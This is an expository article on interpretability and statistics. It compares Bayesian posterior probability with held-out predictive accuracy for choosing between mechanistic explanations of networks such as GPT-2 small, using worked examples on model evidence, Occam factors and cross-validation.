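# Posterior probability and held-out prediction when choosing between explanations of a neural network

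## Explanations of a neural network as rival hypotheses

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Engineers write the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, but nobody chooses the weights themselves, and reading them does not show why the network gives one answer rather than another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour, and by what steps. Such an account is called a mechanistic explanation.

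Several explanations of a neural network often fit the same behaviour. One way to choose between them, taken from Bayesian statistics, is to treat them as rival hypotheses and accept the one that the evidence makes most probable. Another is to accept the one that best predicts new cases. In statistics, these two methods sometimes lead to different choices. Whether this can also happen with explanations of networks depends on what counts as an explanation, as evidence and as a good prediction.

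### Components, features and interventions

Most networks that process text are transformers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer as a stack of layers that read from and write to a shared channel, the residual stream. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the stream holds a list of numbers for each token. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron transforms the numbers at each position separately. The network's components are its heads, its perceptrons and the single units inside the perceptrons, called neurons. An activation is the value a component takes on a particular input, so activations change with every text while the weights stay fixed. At the end, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts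 the logits into probabilities.

The main network discussed below is GPT-2 small, a language model (a network trained to continue text) from 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 heads each, and its residual stream holds 768 numbers per token. It is tiny by current standards, which is a large part of why people have been able to analyze its parts in detail.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept. These patterns are often directions in activation space. Barez and colleagues require a feature to both indicate the concept and affect the network's behaviour. Researchers can search for features with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence came first. A successful probe shows that the activations contain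 the information, but not whether the network uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with networks that encode linguistic properties their task never required.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to reconstruct the activations of the network they are studying. It represents those activations as a much longer list of numbers, and a training penalty keeps almost all of the numbers at zero on any given input. The few non-zero entries are the candidate features active on that input. A widely used autoencoder for GPT-2 small expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 24,576 candidates, each with an automatically written label.

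Features and components are the pieces; a circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. To test such a claim researchers intervene, which means that they deliberately change the network's internal values and watch the output. The two commonest interventions are these:

- **Ablation** overwrites a component's activation with an uninformative value, either zero or the component's average over some reference texts. If the behaviour collapses, the component mattered.
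- **Activation patching** needs two inputs. The researcher runs the network on both and copies a component's activation from one run into the other. If the output moves towards the answer for the donor input, the component carried some of the difference between them.

Researchers test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. This test does not settle what each component does. Hu and colleagues point out that the same effect can fit different accounts of a component's role, and that when researchers remove one head, others partly compensate.

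### Two names and a drink

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Here are two explanations.

- **Explanation A:** the network outputs the name that occurs once.
- **Explanation B:** the network outputs the first name.

Both explanations give "Mary", and both give the right answer for any other sentence built on this template. If the opening names are swapped, as in "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the answer is still "Mary" under A but becomes "John" under B.

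A summarises a real finding. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before, others use this to direct attention away from that name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. A therefore comes with parts and steps, as a mechanistic explanation must, whereas B as stated is only a rule about inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues wrote their 15 sentence templates in both name orders, and the network preferred the non-repeated name 99.3 per cent of the time across 100,000 sentences. This rules out B for GPT-2 small. B is still a useful example because no amount of data with a single name order can distinguish it from A.

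Researchers do propose more serious rivals. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes an algorithm that detects which of the two name orders the sentence has, then outputs the first or second name accordingly. On ordinary prompts this algorithm agrees with A in both orders, so telling them apart requires examining the network's internals rather than swapping names.

Wang and colleagues' patching experiments indicate that the repeated name's position matters more than its identity. They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other, which normally averages 3.55, and then replaced the output of the heads that suppress the repeated name. Reversing the signal about that name's position lowered the difference to −0.99, so the network favoured the wrong name. Reversing the signal about its identity while leaving position alone lowered the difference only to 1.77.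 *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) likewise interprets the main part of these heads' signal as steering attention away from the first or second name position, depending on where the repeated name appeared.

Later evidence also supports this. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt that GPT-2 small answered correctly. The circuits fell into two well-separated clusters, one for each name order. An important name-copying head appears in both clusters but responds to different incoming signals in each. When the repeated name opens the sentence, four heads mark the other name with a signal that an automatic labeller described as "second item in a parallel pair". These labels are suggestive at best. Still, A seems to describe the network's outputs correctly but its computation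 incompletely.

### What an explanation has to get right

Whether "incomplete" counts as a failure depends on the job the explanation is meant to do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this precise by defining an interpretability task as three choices:

1. the questions, with a distribution µ that fixes how often each kind comes up;
2. the set E of admissible explanations, such as circuits or probes;
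3. a measure of error D, which compares an explanation's answer with the network's.

The questions may concern ordinary behaviour, or they may concern interventions ("what would the network output if this activation had the value v?"). The risk of an explanation e is then its average error over the questions:

L(e) = average, over questions q drawn from µ, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

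The best explanation is the one in E with the lowest risk. If several tie for lowest, the task does not identify an explanation.

In the two-names example, let E contain just A and B, and let D be 1 when the explanation and the network name different people and 0 otherwise. If µ covers only prompts in the original order, A and B have the same risk. If half the prompts have the opening names swapped, A's risk for the same network is about 0.007 and B's is about one half.

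The measure of error can matter just as much. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the right name scored above the other name, and got 99.3 per cent. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, counted a success only when the first word GPT-2 small produced was the right name, and got 79.7 per cent on 300 prompts of their own. Some of the difference must come from the prompts, but the stricter criterion also counts as failures some cases where the right name outscores the other name but a different word comes first. An explanation of the network's successes may not explain those failures.

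An average can hide this. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored circuits for the two-names task separately on prompts that GPT-2 small gets right and prompts it gets wrong. With mean ablation outside the circuit, the circuits gave the network's own answer on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts it gets right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it gets wrong. In one test set the network erred on 225 of 26,000 prompts (under 1 per cent), so a circuit can fail to reproduce most of the errors and still have an overall agreement near 99 per cent. Explanation A, read as a strict rule, mispredicts the network's answer on every prompt the network gets wrong, yet its risk is still tiny.

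### Prior, evidence and predictive accuracy

So much for how well an explanation does. How probable it is requires Bayes' rule. In words: the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability that the hypothesis gave to those data. In symbols, for a hypothesis H,

P(H | data) = P(H) × P(data | H) / P(data)

P(H) is the prior probability, P(H | data) is the posterior probability, and P(data | H) is the model evidence, or marginal likelihood. P(data) is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels in any comparison between two of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests computing such posteriors over explanations of networks.

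A and B are rules without exceptions, so each gives probability zero to any output that breaks it. Each therefore needs an error model, an assumed probability that the network departs from what the explanation implies. Suppose this probability is 1 in 100 for both, and a researcher has tried twenty prompts, all in the original name order, with the network giving the expected name every time. Both explanations give these data a probability of 0.99 to the twentieth power, about 0.82, so the posterior equals the prior. If the researcher began by thinking B four times as probable as A, perhaps because it is the simpler rule, B still has a probability of 80 per cent and A 20 per cent. The researcher then tries one swapped prompt, and the network outputs the non-repeated name. A gave that outcome a probability of 0.99 and B only 0.01, so the odds become 99 to 4 in A's favour, and A now has a posterior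 of about 96 per cent.

Few researchers would know the departure rate in advance. When a hypothesis contains an unknown quantity, its evidence is the probability of the data averaged over all possible values of that quantity, weighted by their prior probability. Suppose every departure rate r between 0 and 1 is equally probable beforehand. The evidence for either rule from the first twenty prompts is then the average of (1 − r) to the twentieth power, which is 1/21, or about 0.048. The best-fitting rate, r = 0, gives the same data a probability of 1. The average is far lower because most of the rates the prior allows fit the data badly.

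Choosing r = 0 because twenty prompts contained no exception would be a small case of overfitting, which means adjusting a hypothesis to accidents of the data so that it fits those data better and new data worse. GPT-2 small departs from A on about 7 sentences in 1,000, so about 87 per cent of random batches of twenty would show no departure. The mistake shows up on held-out data, which are cases that nobody used to build, fit or choose the explanation. A hypothesis's predictive accuracy is how well it predicts such cases once it has been fitted.

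A common measure for this is the log score, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis assigned to what happened. It is measured in bits, and lower is better. With r = 0.01, explanation A scores 0.0145 bits on each prompt where the network follows the rule and 6.6 bits on each exception, an average of about 0.06 bits per prompt at GPT-2 small's actual exception rate. With r = 0, it scores zero bits when the network follows the rule and infinitely many on the first exception.

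### Probable and convincing

People also call explanations "plausible", which can mean probable given the data, as computed by Bayes' rule, but in research on explaining language models usually means convincing to a reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and contrasts it with faithfulness, which is how accurately the interpretation reflects the network's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also warns that a fluent and persuasive explanation can miss the computations behind an output. The comparison with predictive accuracy concerns probability, since it would be no surprise if a persuasive explanation predicted badly.

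In practice, a feature's label is easily mistaken for an explanation of the network's behaviour. Moghadasi and Ghaderi give an unusually candid account of how this happens. They looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were more active when GPT-2 small failed the two-names task than when it succeeded. The strongest was active on 42 of 61 failures and 3 of 239 successes, and its label was "cryptographic keys". The network also failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object changing hands was "the keys". Together, these results suggested that the word activates a concept from computer security, which disrupts the choice of name. If so, ablating the feature should have raised accuracy on those 45 prompts, but accuracy fell from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent. When they drew new sets of prompts with other random seeds, the network still had trouble with "the keys", but a different feature ranked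 first in the four new runs. The ablation doesn't rule out more complicated versions of the explanation, involving several features or an earlier layer. The simple version was supported by a striking correlation, but the feature's label should not have counted as evidence for it.

A network with random weights is a stricter test of explanation methods, since it has learned nothing for them to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches all produce plausible-looking explanations of such networks. Looking plausible is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

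Bayes' rule does not offer full protection, because researchers must use judgement to choose both the prior and the list of candidate explanations. An explanation that sounds right tends to get a high prior, and in the twenty-prompt example the prior alone kept B ahead. An explanation that nobody thought to list gets no probability.

After those twenty prompts, B had the higher posterior probability, yet A would have predicted the swapped prompts far better. This is a rank reversal, meaning that one of two hypotheses has the higher posterior probability and the other has the higher predictive accuracy. The example is contrived, since it needed a lopsided prior and a kind of prompt missing from the data, and a single new observation undid it. The question is whether rank reversals also occur with real networks, so that when two explanations of the same behaviour are given the same data, the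 more probable one can be worse at predicting held-out cases.

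## How model evidence and predictive accuracy come apart

The posterior can favour the hypothesis that predicts worse even when both hypotheses start out equally probable and the data are a fair sample of future cases. The rank reversal between explanations A and B, by contrast, required a lopsided prior or a gap in the data. When the priors are equal, the posterior depends only on the model evidence, so the cause of a reversal must lie in what the evidence measures.

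### Evidence as a running total

Let θ stand for the unknown parameters of a hypothesis H. Written as an integral, the evidence is

P(data | H) = ∫ P(data | θ, H) × P(θ | H) dθ

The same quantity is also a product of predictions. For cases x₁ to xₙ taken in order,

P(x₁, …, xₙ | H) = P(x₁ | H) × P(x₂ | x₁, H) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, H)

Each factor is the probability of the next case under H, after updating the distribution over θ on the earlier cases. In *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, Mattei (2019) traces this predictive interpretation back at least to the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984.

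The two formulas agree on the twenty prompts from the two-names task when every departure rate is equally probable beforehand. Before any data, either rule gives the expected name probability 1/2. This rises to 2/3 after one confirmation, 3/4 after two, and so on up to 20/21 for the twentieth prompt. When these fractions are multiplied, they cancel to 1/21, the same value the integral gave.

In log scores, the product becomes a sum of 4.39 bits. The first three predictions contribute 2 bits and the last ten only 0.93. The early predictions were poor because they were made with little data on how rarely the network departs from the rule. Their poor scores hardly matter to someone who wants a prediction for the twenty-first prompt, but the evidence weights early and late predictions equally.

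There is also a geometrical way to see the penalty, which Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, set out. If the data leave only a narrow range of θ plausible, around a best value θ̂, the integral is roughly a height times a width:

P(data | H) ≈ P(data | θ̂, H) × (width of the posterior over θ / width of the prior over θ)

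The ratio of widths is called the Occam factor, after Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. It is small when a hypothesis's prior covers many parameter values that the data exclude. Lotfi and colleagues compare a straight line through the origin with a sum of 100 powers of x, where every coefficient has the same prior. If the data lie on a line, both hypotheses contain a good fit. But the sum of powers can also produce many other curves, so it gives this line far less probability. The Occam factor and the loss from poor early predictions are the same penalty, computed in different ways.

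### A fixed rate against a free one

The simplest numerical example has one parameter. Each trial is a success or a failure, and the true success rate is 0.6. The fixed-rate hypothesis sets the rate to exactly 0.5, while the free-rate hypothesis gives it a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The two hypotheses have equal prior probabilities, and 58 of 100 trials succeed.

The fixed-rate hypothesis gives this sequence a probability of 0.5 to the hundredth power, a total log score of 100 bits. For the free-rate hypothesis the evidence is

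∫ θ⁵⁸ (1 − θ)⁴² dθ = 58! × 42! / 101!

which comes to 101.17 bits. The difference of 1.17 bits makes the fixed-rate hypothesis 2.25 times as probable as its rival, so its posterior probability is 69 per cent.

For the next trial, the free-rate hypothesis predicts success with probability (58 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 0.578. This is a case of a standard formula in Heckerman (1996), *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*. Since the true rate is 0.6, its expected log score on a new case is

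0.6 × log₂(1/0.578) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.422) = 0.972 bits

The fixed-rate hypothesis scores 1 bit on every case, whatever the outcome. A forecaster who knew the true rate would average 0.971 bits. The less probable hypothesis therefore predicts better, and it has almost no room to improve.

The Occam factor explains the discrepancy. A rate of 0.58 makes the data 3.6 times as probable as a rate of 0.5 does. But after 100 trials the plausible rates span only about an eighth of the original range, so the Occam factor is 0.12. Multiplying the two gives about 0.44, or 1/2.25. In bits, the better fit adds 1.86 to the log evidence, and having to learn the rate subtracts 3.03. If six of the first ten trials were successes, nearly half of that loss (1.45 bits) occurred in those ten trials.

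| | 58 successes in 100 | 600 successes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total log score, fixed rate | 100 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Total log score, free rate | 101.17 bits | 975.64 bits |
| Part of the free-rate total due to learning the rate | 3.03 bits | 4.69 bits |
| Expected score on a new case, fixed rate | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected score on a new case, free rate | 0.972 bits | 0.971 bits |

With 600 successes in 1,000 trials, the evidence favours the free rate by 24 bits, or odds of about 20 million to one. The advantage in fit grows in proportion to the number of trials, while the penalty for learning one parameter grows only as half its logarithm. Ten times as much data added 1.66 bits to the penalty.

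A count of 58 is an ordinary result. The evidence favours the fixed rate for any count from 40 to 60, but the free-rate hypothesis predicts better for counts from 51 to 60, so the two rankings disagree there. When the true rate is 0.6, a batch of 100 trials produces a count between 51 and 60 about 51 per cent of the time.

Evidence and predictive accuracy disagree for longer when the fixed hypothesis is closer to the truth. If the true rate were 0.51, the free-rate hypothesis would typically start to predict better after roughly 2,500 trials, but the evidence would not favor it until roughly 24,000. The disagreement would matter little in practice, though, because the fixed rate would lose only 0.0003 bits per case.

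### The catch-up phenomenon

The evidence is wrong by a modest margin with one parameter, but the margin can be enormous when the better hypothesis has thousands of parameters to learn. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2018) compares two Markov chains that predict Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. The first-order chain predicts each character from the one before it, and the second-order chain uses the previous two. Every table of character probabilities starts from a uniform prior.

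A second-order chain looks further back than a first-order chain, which helps it predict, but it takes much longer to learn. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, for instance, a first-order chain has 2,450 free probabilities and a second-order chain has 122,500. On the novel, the first-order chain predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and was then ahead by roughly 40,000 bits. The second-order chain predicted better after that, but its total did not catch up until about 310,000 characters.

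For about 210,000 characters, the posterior favoured the chain that predicted worse by an average of 0.19 bits per character. At its peak, that chain's lead corresponded to odds of 2 to the power 40,000. A rank reversal can therefore occur even when the posterior probability is very close to 1. Averaging the two chains' predictions, weighted by posterior probability, does not help, because almost all the weight stays on the first-order chain until the totals meet. Van Erven and colleagues stress that both chains are crude models of text and serve only as an illustration. They report that their theorems and other experiments show the same pattern with more realistic models.

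Their diagnosis is that an ordinary prior over models assumes that one model is best at every sample size. They replace it with a prior over schedules. A schedule s says which model to use at the start, after how many cases to change to another, and so on for any number of changes. If q(data | s) is the probability that the data receive when the predictions follow schedule s, and π(s) is the schedule's prior probability, the switch distribution is

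p(data) = sum, over all schedules s, of π(s) × q(data | s)

Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over schedules, which determines the probability that each model is the one to use for the next case.

This works because changing models adds little to the total log score. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so the total log score of the switch distribution exceeds that of the best schedule by at most minus log₂ π(s), where π(s) is that schedule's prior probability. If that probability were one in a billion, the excess would be at most 30 bits, compared with the 40,000 bits at stake in the novel. On the novel, the switch distribution began following the second-order chain almost as soon as that chain became the better predictor. The calculation is also practical, because its running time grows in proportion to the number of cases times the number of models.

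Van Erven and colleagues also prove that, under conditions only slightly stronger than the usual ones, the method still finds a true model in the long run. They propose it as a way to resolve the conflict between the selection criteria AIC and BIC. The method is still Bayesian, but its posterior now concerns which model predicts best at the current sample size rather than which model produced the data.

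### When exact evidence misleads

In the novel, the lag came from the sheer number of parameters. A vague prior on a single parameter can have a similar effect, as Lotfi and colleagues show with numbers drawn from a bell curve of variance 1 and unknown mean. The prior for the mean is itself a bell curve, with variance σ². After N observations, the prediction for the next one has variance

1 + 1/(1/σ² + N)

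With five observations, the predictive variance is 1.196 when σ² is 10 and 1.200 when σ² is 1,000, so the predictions are practically the same. But the evidence contains a factor of 1/√(1 + Nσ²), which makes it about ten times lower for the vaguer prior, and raising σ² further can make it arbitrarily low. Lotfi and colleagues also constructed a third prior that is concentrated around the wrong value, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.07. It fits the data badly but still has higher evidence than a vague prior that predicts well.

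Their other exact example is closer to a realistic choice between models. They drew 100 slightly noisy points from a curve made of sine and cosine waves at nine frequencies. One model included all nine frequencies and so contained the true curve, while the other included only the lowest three and visibly missed the curve's shape. In both models, every wave's coefficient had the same prior, with variance 1. The log evidence was 53.8 for the three-frequency model and 28.9 for the nine-frequency model. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the odds favour the model that misses the curve by more than 60 billion to one.

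Lotfi and colleagues then plotted the successive factors in the evidence, averaged over 200 orderings of the data. The nine-frequency model predicted new points better after about 50 data points, but the other model had higher evidence up to 297. Choosing by evidence between those two sizes would have meant picking the worse predictor.

The evidence favoured the small model because of the large model's prior, not its size. In the true curve, the coefficients tended to shrink as the frequency rose, but the nine-frequency model's original prior put too much probability on curves with strong high-frequency waves. The model needed its first fifty or so data points to correct for this. When Lotfi and colleagues gave it a prior under which the coefficients shrank in the same way as in the true curve, its evidence was comparable to the small model's. It also predicted about as well as the small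 model on little data and as well as the original large model on plenty.

Evidence can also fail in the opposite direction, by favouring a hypothesis that overfits. The integral protects against overfitting only in the parameters it averages over, but researchers often tune the prior itself to maximise the evidence. Lotfi and colleagues did this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that puts a prior directly on curves, and used a small neural network to set the prior's average curve. After they tuned the prior on the first 50 of 100 points, the model fitted those points closely but made confident, wrong predictions for the rest. The tuning had in effect fitted the prior to the data, which the Occam factor does not penalise.

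### Network architectures and the Laplace approximation

All the failures so far involve evidence that someone could compute exactly. For a neural network treated as a statistical model, with its weights as θ, nobody can do the integral, so researchers approximate it. The usual choice is the Laplace approximation, which finds one peak of the posterior, at weights ŵ, and fits a bell curve to it:

log P(data | H) ≈ log P(data | ŵ, H) + log P(ŵ | H) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det C

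Here d is the number of weights and C is a matrix that measures how sharply the peak curves in each direction.

Lotfi and colleagues tested how well this approximation predicts which network design will classify images best. They followed the set-up of an earlier paper by Alexander Immer and colleagues, which had recommended choosing by evidence. The candidates were 25 architectures, some plain convolutional networks and some residual networks, with varying depth and width. They trained each one for 250 passes through CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. They then ranked the architectures by approximate evidence and by test accuracy, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. To compute test accuracy, they averaged the predictions over 20 sets of weights drawn from the approximate posterior.

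The correlation between the evidence and accuracy rankings depended on the prior precision λ, which sets how tightly the prior holds the weights near zero. The correlation was positive at λ = 100, negative at λ = 0.1, and more negative at λ = 0.001. At the two lower values, architectures with more evidence tended to be less accurate. Changing λ had little effect on the accuracies themselves.

Part of this would probably happen even if the evidence were computed exactly. For each weight that the data determine well, reducing λ from 100 to 0.001 lowers the evidence by about 8 bits, just as widening the prior did in the bell-curve example. Large networks have more such weights, so their evidence falls more.

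Part of the gap between model evidence and predictive accuracy comes from approximating the evidence. Lotfi and colleagues give an example in which the data depend on a parameter w only through sin(w), and w has a uniform prior from −α to α. Widening the range brings in more values of w that fit equally well, so the true evidence stays roughly constant. The Laplace approximation accounts for only one peak of the posterior, so its estimate of the evidence keeps falling as the range widens. Posteriors over network weights also have many peaks. The approximation is also very sensitive to the number of weights.

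The experiment does not show how much of the negative correlation comes from each source. Lotfi and colleagues note that almost all their other experiments used exact evidence and gave similar results. This is a good argument that the approximation is not the only cause, but a weaker one for these 25 architectures.

The correlation also became positive again when they tuned a separate λ for each layer by maximising the evidence. When they tuned a single λ for the whole network, the correlation was positive across all architectures together but still negative among the plain convolutional ones. Defenders of the evidence can take these results as a sign that it works with a sensible prior. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the theory has no rule for how many such settings to tune, and that too much tuning leads back to overfitting.

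A smaller experiment varied the amount of data. It used six architectures, from 62,006 weights to about 20 million, and training sets of 250 to 45,000 images. Higher approximate evidence went with better test log scores on small training sets, but with worse scores on larger ones. In principle the evidence should recover with enough data, as in the wave example, but Lotfi and colleagues say that these networks are far from that point.

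### Cross-validation and the early predictions

If early predictions cause the problem, an obvious remedy is to stop counting them. Comparing the evidence with cross-validation, the standard way to estimate predictive accuracy, helps show what this changes. It holds out some of the data, fits the hypothesis to the rest, scores the hypothesis's predictions for the held-out cases, and repeats this with other splits.

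Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that the evidence is itself a form of cross-validation. Let S(p) be the average log probability that a hypothesis gives to a held-out case, taken over every possible way of holding out p of the n cases. Then

log P(data | H) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n)

When the order of the cases carries no information, the evidence is the same for every ordering, so we can average the logarithm of the product formula over all orderings. In a random ordering, the i-th factor is the predictive probability of a randomly chosen case, given i − 1 other randomly chosen cases. Its average logarithm is S(p) with p = n − i + 1, and adding these averages over i gives the log evidence. For example, suppose the data are two successes. With one case held out, the free-rate hypothesis predicts success with probability 2/3, based on the other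 case. With both held out, it predicts each success with probability 1/2. The logarithms of 2/3 and 1/2 add up to the logarithm of 1/3, which is the log evidence.

The evidence and cross-validation both measure prediction, but the evidence averages over every amount of training data, from all but one of the cases down to none. Fong and Holmes note that 10 per cent of the terms in this average come from predictions that used less than 5 per cent of the data on average, and that the last term, S(n), uses no training data and scores only the prior.

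They suggest using part of the data for preparatory training and counting only the predictions made after it. In one test, they generated 100 points from a straight line plus noise and compared a constant, a straight line and a quadratic. The prior on the slope and curvature coefficients was either tight (variance 0.1) or very vague (variance 10,000). Higher scores are better, and the scores after preparatory training are rescaled to be comparable with the evidence.

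| Score | Prior variance | Constant | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log evidence | 0.1 | −158.82 | −155.57 | −156.12 |
| Log evidence | 10,000 | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 |
| After 10% preparatory training | 0.1 | −153.80 | −150.39 | −150.94 |
| After 10% preparatory training | 10,000 | −153.80 | −150.91 | −152.30 |

With the vague prior, the constant model has the highest evidence, even though it is the wrong model. Training the models on ten data points first is enough to rank the straight line first under both priors.

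The conditional marginal likelihood of Lotfi and colleagues is essentially the same idea. It drops the first m − 1 factors from the product and keeps

P(xₘ, …, xₙ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁, H)

The result depends on which cases come first, so the paper also defines a version that averages over orderings. In the fixed-rate example, suppose the 58 successes fall evenly, 29 in each half. Over the first 50 trials, the free-rate hypothesis has a log loss of 51.61 bits, compared with 50 for the fixed rate. Over the second 50, it has a log loss of 49.56 bits, again compared with 50. Conditioning on the first half gives odds of 1.35 to 1 for the free rate, whereas the full evidence gave 2.25 to 1 against it. This favours the right hypothesis, but only narrowly, because half the data no longer count towards the choice.

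In the wave example, conditioning on 85 of the 100 points likewise reversed the preference in favour of the nine-frequency model. In the architecture experiments, Lotfi and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of the data, used 5 per cent to adjust the spread of the approximate posterior, and scored the remaining 15 per cent. This score correlated positively with test accuracy at both high and low values of λ. The main exceptions were the largest convolutional networks, which were accurate but overconfident, and adjusting their confidence improved the agreement. Conditioning does not prevent the overfitting that comes from tuning, though, because a researcher who maximises the score is still fitting the held-out cases.

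The fullest published reply is Andreas Kirsch's *On Bayesian Model Selection*, a post in the 2024 blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Kirsch agrees that the full evidence is rarely the right tool for choosing a trained model, but doubts that the conditional version is the best replacement. The conditional version scores the held-out cases jointly, updating the hypothesis on each case before predicting the next. Someone who trains a model once and then uses it unchanged needs the average score on single new cases, which ordinary cross-validation estimates.

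The two scores can differ a lot. In an example from Lotfi and colleagues' appendix, two sets of parameters are equally probable. One gives two held-out cases probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Scored separately, each case has an average probability of 0.5, and the product is 0.25. Scored jointly, the pair has a probability of only 0.09, because neither set of parameters predicts both cases well.

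Kirsch also ran a small regression with 64 input variables and up to 500 training cases, comparing three combinations of prior and noise level. The full evidence did not identify the best predictor. The conditional version, conditioned on half the data, identified it only after about 400 cases. Kirsch concludes that all of these criteria can fail, and that their rankings agree once there are enough data, though a large network may need an impractical amount. Lotfi and colleagues themselves report that a plain held-out score tracked test accuracy about as well as the conditional marginal likelihood, provided the predictions were averaged over the posterior. The held-out score looks sufficient for choosing among a handful of candidates. The conditional version has a clearer advantage when there are thousands of settings to tune, because repeated cross-validation would be too slow.

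### What the evidence is good for

Some statisticians think this criticism goes too far. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) answers Lotfi and colleagues with PAC-Bayes theorems, which limit, with high probability, how badly a hypothesis will predict new cases from the same source. Under certain conditions, this limit falls as the evidence rises. The *Primer* calls the debate "far from concluded" and notes that choosing by evidence has worked well in practice. Mattei makes the same case in more detail. The candidate with the most evidence has the lowest limit, and when two candidates have equal priors, their limits differ by the logarithm of the ratio of their evidence, divided by the number of cases.

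The guarantee limits how badly a hypothesis is likely to predict, so a hypothesis with a weaker guarantee can still predict better. If the theorem's constants are the same for both hypotheses in the fixed-rate example, the fixed rate has the better guarantee after 100 trials, by 1.17/100, or about 0.012 bits per case. The free rate still predicts better, by 0.028 bits.

In the extended version of their paper, Lotfi and colleagues add two limits to the theorem. It holds only for a prior chosen before seeing the data, so it does not apply if the prior is tuned. And it concerns predictions from a single set of parameters drawn at random from the posterior, whereas Bayesian predictions average over the whole posterior, which often works much better.

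A stronger defence is that the evidence can distinguish hypotheses that held-out prediction cannot. Suppose the true rate is exactly 0.5 and 1,000 trials bring 500 successes. The free-rate hypothesis now predicts success with probability 501/1,002, which is also 0.5, so both hypotheses get the same held-out score on the next case. The evidence favours the fixed rate by 25 to 1, up from 8 to 1 after 50 successes in 100, and the odds keep growing with more data. This is an example of consistency, which means that if one of the candidates is true, its posterior probability approaches 1 as the data accumulate, under fairly general conditions. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out a single case at a time, is not consistent in general. Fong and Holmes cite a proof that it can be inconsistent even for choosing variables in a linear regression.

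Consistency depends on the prior staying fixed while the data grow. If the data stay fixed and the prior becomes vaguer, the simplest candidate eventually has the highest evidence whatever the data show, a result known as the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Mattei illustrates it with daily ozone levels in New York. As the prior on the regression coefficients becomes very wide, selection by posterior probability excludes wind speed, temperature and sunlight as predictors, one after another. This is a problem in practice because people often choose vague priors in the hope of being neutral.

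Lotfi and colleagues do not count sensitivity to the prior as a defect, because they see the prior as part of the hypothesis being tested. In their view, the evidence measures how probable the data are under a hypothesis with its stated prior, while predictive accuracy concerns the same hypothesis after it has learned from the data. The evidence is thus a running total of how well each hypothesis has predicted so far, whereas predictive accuracy is about how well it will predict next. Over the 100 trials, someone forecasting with the fixed rate would have done better by 1.17 bits.

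The distinction between model evidence and predictive accuracy disappears for hypotheses that have nothing left to fit to the data. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory could not fully account for. An undiscovered planet, a belt of debris or an altered law of gravity could each have been adjusted to fit many different orbits. General relativity allowed essentially one, the observed one, so its evidence was much higher. It also had nothing to adjust, so it would have made the same prediction before the data as after. When this is true of both rivals, every factor in the evidence tests the same predictions that they will make about new cases. The evidence and the held-out score can then disagree only by chance, provided the new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

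## True models that predict worse, and choices among models that are all false

In the fixed-rate and wave examples, the hypothesis that contained the truth also predicted better, but the evidence favoured the other hypothesis. A true hypothesis can also predict worse than a false one. In most real problems, every candidate is false to some degree, so the posterior divides its probability among hypotheses that are all wrong.

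### Leaving out a real cause

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives a simple example from linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of measured quantities called predictors. Suppose the truth is

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

where β₁ and β₂ are unknown coefficients and ε is random noise with variance σ². Both x₁ and x₂ are real causes of y. One researcher estimates both coefficients by least squares, which means choosing the values that minimise the total squared error on the data. Another leaves out x₂ and estimates only a coefficient for x₁. The second model is wrong, but it may still predict new cases better.

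The expected squared error on a new case has three parts:

expected squared error = noise variance + bias² + variance of the prediction

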